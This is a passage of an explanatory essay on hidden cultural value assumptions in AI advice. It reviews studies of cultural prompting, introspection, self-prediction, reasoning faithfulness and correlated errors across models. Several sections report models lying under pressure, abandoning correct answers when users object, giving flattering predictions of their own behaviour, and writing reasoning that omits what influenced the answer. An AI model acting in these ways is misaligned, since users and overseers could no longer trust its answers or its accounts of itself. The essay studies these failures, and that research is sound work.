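If the advice improves when the prompt names Indonesia, an operator can put the country in the system prompt. This cultural prompting usually helps, as Tao and colleagues found, but not for every country or model. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) named a country in every prompt and compared many models' moral scores with the World Values Survey. The correlation was 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B but −0.33 for the much larger Llama 2 70B, which tended to rate acts as more acceptable in countries where people found them less acceptable. The human figures are flawed because the researchers counted missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes countries with many missing answers look stricter.

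The newer models that Abels and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, still had larger errors for countries that are rare in training data. The researchers used the United Kingdom and nine countries at the extremes of the survey's cultural map. When the prompt named a country, Gemma 4's answers moved towards that country's position on the map but consistently fell short of it, as other models' answers had in the study of everyday norms.

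Naming a country also produces too little variety, in two ways. First, the answers differ too little between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, while the human scores were spread out. This can make a model look better than it is. A model that scores every country 50 will seem accurate for a country whose real score is 45, although it has learned nothing about that country.

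The second is within a country. Abels and colleagues sampled 2,000 simulated people for each prompt, and many landed on the same spot of the map, whereas real respondents were widely scattered. An operator who tests an app on such simulated Indonesians would hear from hardly any who disagree with their neighbours. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out but pulls their average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore added a correction:

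q ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

Here p is the model's probability for an answer, r is that answer's position on the scale, T is the temperature, q is the new probability, and β is the value that restores the original average. Suppose a model gives the five points of a scale probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10%, 80% and 5%, for an average of 3.84. A temperature of 2 cuts the fourth point's probability to 52% but lowers the average to 3.54. The correction restores the average and leaves the fourth point at 57%, so the answers are still more varied than at the start. This adjustment makes a simulated population more realistic, but an operator can't use it to determine which answer suits a particular user.

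Naming a country in a prompt sometimes makes a model's answers worse. Khan and colleagues told their models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, and the replies were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap may arise because a country's average blends many opinions while a model picks one option. Stereotypes may also contribute, since a country's name can lead a model to draw on outsiders' descriptions of that country. The model could then tell an Indonesian who wants to leave home to obey her parents because she is Indonesian.

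Abels and colleagues had more success with descriptions of values. They turned real respondents' answers about topics such as religion and authority into short written profiles, had the models answer other questions as those people, and averaged the results. Errors fell for most combinations of model and country, and fell most in countries such as Ghana. Once a profile described someone's values, adding their nationality made little difference. The profiles and the test questions came from the same survey, and the method predicts populations better than individuals, so the result may not apply to advice.

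It does suggest that an app should ask users about their values instead of inferring them from their country. Before advising Barkin's friend, the model could have asked how much he cared about staying on good terms with his relatives. If he had said that this mattered more to him than winning the argument, he could easily have seen that advice to cut them off didn't suit him.

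## Why the model's own account and agreement between models do not reveal them

Asking a model which values its advice rests on is quicker than reading hundreds of its answers, but does not work well because models have little information about how training shaped them. Putting the same question to several models and trusting the answer they share does not work well either, because models often share the same assumptions.

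When a deployed model answers, it has only its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusted) and the text of the conversation. The weights don't record which documents shaped them. Each document changed many of the numbers slightly, and later documents changed the same numbers again. A model therefore can't look up whether its advice about mothers came from parenting blogs, novels or an annotator's ratings. It has even less information about text that was missing from its training data. If a filter removed every essay by someone who was glad to have stayed with their parents, the model's weights would be the same as if nobody had written those essays.

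Asking the model to check its own answer for bias doesn't reveal its assumptions, because the check uses the same weights that produced the answer. The model may also have learned good arguments against those assumptions, but someone has to think to ask for them.

A model may still state, correctly, that its training text leans towards the West. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that a true statement of this kind is self-knowledge only if it also depends on what it describes, so that it would change if the thing described changed. A model that calls itself a transformer may only be repeating what training taught it to say. Similarly, a model could have learned about Western bias from articles about AI, and might repeat the claim even if its own corpus were mostly Indonesian.

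### Trained preferences that models can report

Some models can describe tendencies that no training text mentioned. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as preferring a gamble to a smaller guaranteed reward, and found that the models could then describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated the tests on open models, with questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model trained on gambles described itself correctly every time, and a model trained to write insecure code did so 85% of the time.

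Adding a single vector to the models' hidden states reproduced nearly the whole effect. Such a vector could push a model towards risk, making it both choose the gamble and answer "risk" without examining its own choices. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were also nearly unrelated, so the experiment gives no evidence of a general ability to report learned behaviour.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more detailed reports. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented decision-makers, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each decision-maker compared two options using five attributes:

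score of an option = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Here a is how much of an attribute the option has, and w is the weight the decision-maker gives it. The researchers drew the weights at random and never showed them to the models. Macbeth was as likely to dislike natural light as to like it, so the models couldn't work out his preferences from common sense. After training, the researchers estimated each model's weights from its new choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to report them. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models' guesses, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the trained models' correlations to about 0.75.

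For choices that the researchers hadn't trained, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40 before that extra training and about 0.7 after it. These cases are closer to value assumptions, since nobody installed the preferences on purpose. But a model that correctly reports preferring quiet flats may only be stating the common-sense view of what most buyers prefer. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, because the fine-tuning could have taught them the reports along with the preferences.

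The researchers also named the five attributes in every question. A value assumption is more like a sixth attribute that nobody listed. A model might accurately report how much weight it gives to a daughter's career and her mother's health without mentioning that it treats the decision as the daughter's alone.

### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested introspection by changing a model's hidden states. He recorded the pattern these states form for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They often did so before the concept had affected what they wrote, so in those cases they couldn't have inferred it from their output. Other details in their replies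 may have been made up.

In another of Lindsey's tests, the researchers put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it didn't belong. The model called it an accident. When they also planted the concept of bread in its earlier hidden states, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account depended on its internal state, which is evidence of some introspection, but it couldn't tell that the researchers had altered that state.

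A model can also contain information that doesn't reach its answer. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found signs of planted concepts in the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although its written answers almost always denied them. Adding a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Detection also depends on the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), detection rates were below 32% for 258 of 500 concepts.

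In these experiments, researchers plant something unusual and ask the model to notice it. A default value is probably harder to notice because it is present in ordinary answers too. None of the experiments tested whether a model could detect a preference for personal choice that it had always had.

### Predictions about their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's descriptions of itself are specific to that model. They used nine sets of tests to measure behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects in 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each model predicted how often it would show the behaviour in different conditions, and made the same predictions for "capable AI agents in general". The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the model's measured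 behaviour.

| Information given | The model about itself | The model about AI in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than general predictions about AI. They were also more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, but it sometimes did.

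Despite the weak results, there was something particular to know about a model's behaviour. In some of the tests, nearly all the reliable variation in it was specific to that model. Training can help. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training.

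A model's questionnaire answers can also differ from its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary answers. The self-descriptions were very consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09. For deference, which here means staying within the request and withholding judgement, the correlation was −0.10, but this figure is uncertain because the human ratings weren't very reliable. The correlation for caution, −0.14, is firmer because people's ratings of caution were the most reliable.

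Ratings by other models can make a self-description look better supported than it is. Contreras studied 25 models on a trait that roughly means being an engaged, adaptable assistant. The models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by three language models, but only 0.18 with ratings by people. With so few models, the difference is only suggestive, but an operator who confirmed one model's account by asking another might be measuring a shared idea of what a good assistant is like.

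### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models state with the actions they choose. It combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values into 7,392 cases. In each case, a model stated how far it agreed with the value and, separately, chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. For the value "social power", one action was deciding which health care provider the whole family should visit and making sure everyone complied.

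Across seven models, statements conflicted with choices in 14% to 19% of cases. Shen and colleagues also report F1 scores, from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, and call the lowest strikingly low. These scores exaggerate the gap because they measure only how well the models' "disagree" answers matched, and models disagreed in only 20% to 30% of cases. GPT-3.5's statements and choices still matched 81% of the time.

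The 81% match is also less impressive than it sounds. If a model agreed with 75% of values and chose the matching action 75% of the time, with no connection between the two, its answers and actions would still match in 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Some of the conflicts may come from badly written actions, since people who checked a sample judged only 88% of the actions correct.

GPT-4o mini's stated answers expressed disagreement with "authority" and "obedient", but some of the largest gaps between its stated answers and its choices were for "independent" and "choosing own goals". The gap for "choosing own goals" was the largest of all 56 values for the Philippines but small for the United States. An operator in the Philippines who asked this model about personal choice would therefore learn less about its behaviour than one in the United States.

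The "actions" were still multiple-choice answers, so they may differ from what a model does in a long conversation. Newer work comparing models' self-descriptions with their choices in described situations also finds an inconsistent relationship. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models that rated themselves higher on particular statements about some traits generally showed less of those traits in the corresponding situations.

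### The premise that reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator might look there for the assumption. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, they often add a hint to the prompt, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out part of why the model gave that answer.

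Models often don't mention what influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models relied on hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models tend to report their reasoning more faithfully than other models, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that one study behind this finding tested only a single kind of hint, on exam questions. The 20% figure isn't a general rate, because results also vary with the model and the task.

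*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) says that faithful reasoning must determine the answer, contain all the information from the prompt that affects the answer, and change the answer when the reasoning is altered. Reasoning about family advice could meet all three conditions and still leave out a value assumption. Suppose a model reasons that a daughter should take a job away from home because she wants it, her mother is in good health, and they can visit each other. Every fact comes from the prompt, and changing one might change the advice. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that the daughter's wish outweighs her mother's when nobody's health is at risk. That premise came from training, so a test that checks whether the reasoning covers the prompt wouldn't detect that it is missing.

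People leave out premises too, and listeners who disagree can ask for them. A model can also generate the premise when asked, but its answer is new text and may not describe what produced the advice.

A balanced explanation doesn't show that a model is impartial either. In the medical dilemmas, a model could discuss the principles on both sides of a case and still make the same choice nearly every time. Chandak and colleagues add that models may devote more of an explanation to the principles that support their choice.

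### Mistakes that models share

Asking several models would help more if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, in two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
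|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies. This may be because accurate models fail mainly on questions with a plausible wrong option. Errors in the answer key could add to the effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

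*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which one.

Shared web text, shared post-training data and distillation are all plausible causes of this agreement. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls by training on number sequences the other model had generated. The study did not find this effect when the two models started from different base models. In the distillation experiments by Liu and colleagues, however, political preferences also passed between model families.

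Questions of value have no answer key, so researchers can't count shared errors in the same way, but they can measure how much answers vary. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Kim and colleagues cite a similar result from Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

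Models don't always agree. The twelve models in Chandak and colleagues' study differed about as much as the physicians in how they weighed medical principles, so a second model could offer a different view on a medical dilemma. But on family conflicts, the three models in Jeripity Venkata's audit, each from a different company, all strongly favoured autonomy. Even models from different countries can share a leaning, as when Chinese models gave American-like moral answers.

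### What five matching answers are worth

The value of agreement depends on how independent the models are. If all their errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging n models reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. With that correlation, the three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 2.1. The 0.77 may exaggerate the models' similarity, because an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

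An invented example shows the effect on advice. Suppose five models all tell a daughter to take a job in another city. Before asking, she thinks there is an even chance that this advice suits her own values. Each model would give it 80% of the time if it suits her and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Also suppose that, with probability s, all five simply repeat one answer from a shared source, and otherwise they answer independently. Then:

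P(all five agree, if it suits her) = s × 0.8 + (1 − s) × 0.8⁵

P(all five agree, if it doesn't) = s × 0.4 + (1 − s) × 0.4⁵

Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the evidence.

| Chance of a shared source (s) | Strength of the evidence | Probability that the advice suits her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 97% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

A single model's answer would raise the probability to 67%. If there is a 70% chance that the models share a source, the other four answers add only three percentage points. Even a 20% chance removes most of the evidence that five independent answers would provide, because five models repeating one source are far more likely to agree on a wrong answer than five independent models.

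The example also makes a favourable assumption, that each model's advice depends on whether the job suits her. If the models favour the job 80% of the time whatever her values are, both probabilities are 80% and the strength of the evidence is 1. Her estimate should then stay at 50%, however many models she asks.

### Information from outside the models

Open corpora would let researchers look for patterns in the training data that a model can't report. They could count how often stories about adult children end with the child leaving home and how often with the child staying, and check which of these stories the filters removed. The counts wouldn't prove that the stories caused the model's advice, but they would show whether the model had much chance to learn the alternative.

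With access to base models, researchers could run the advice-column test on commercial models as well as open ones. The companies would also have to disclose whether the pretraining data included examples of assistants' answers.

Human comparison groups are the most direct check and don't require a developer's cooperation, but they have to include people who would object to the advice. If 20% of a community would advise the daughter to stay, a random panel of 10 people has an 11% chance of including none of them (0.8¹⁰), while a panel of 25 has a 0.4% chance. Even a large panel could miss them if everyone on it came from one university.

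Researchers should begin the comparison before they see any model's answer. They could ask people in Jakarta what the daughter ought to consider, then search the models' answers for each consideration. If many people mention who will pay for the younger children's schooling and no model's answer does, the researchers have found an omission that asking the models to explain their answers could not have revealed.
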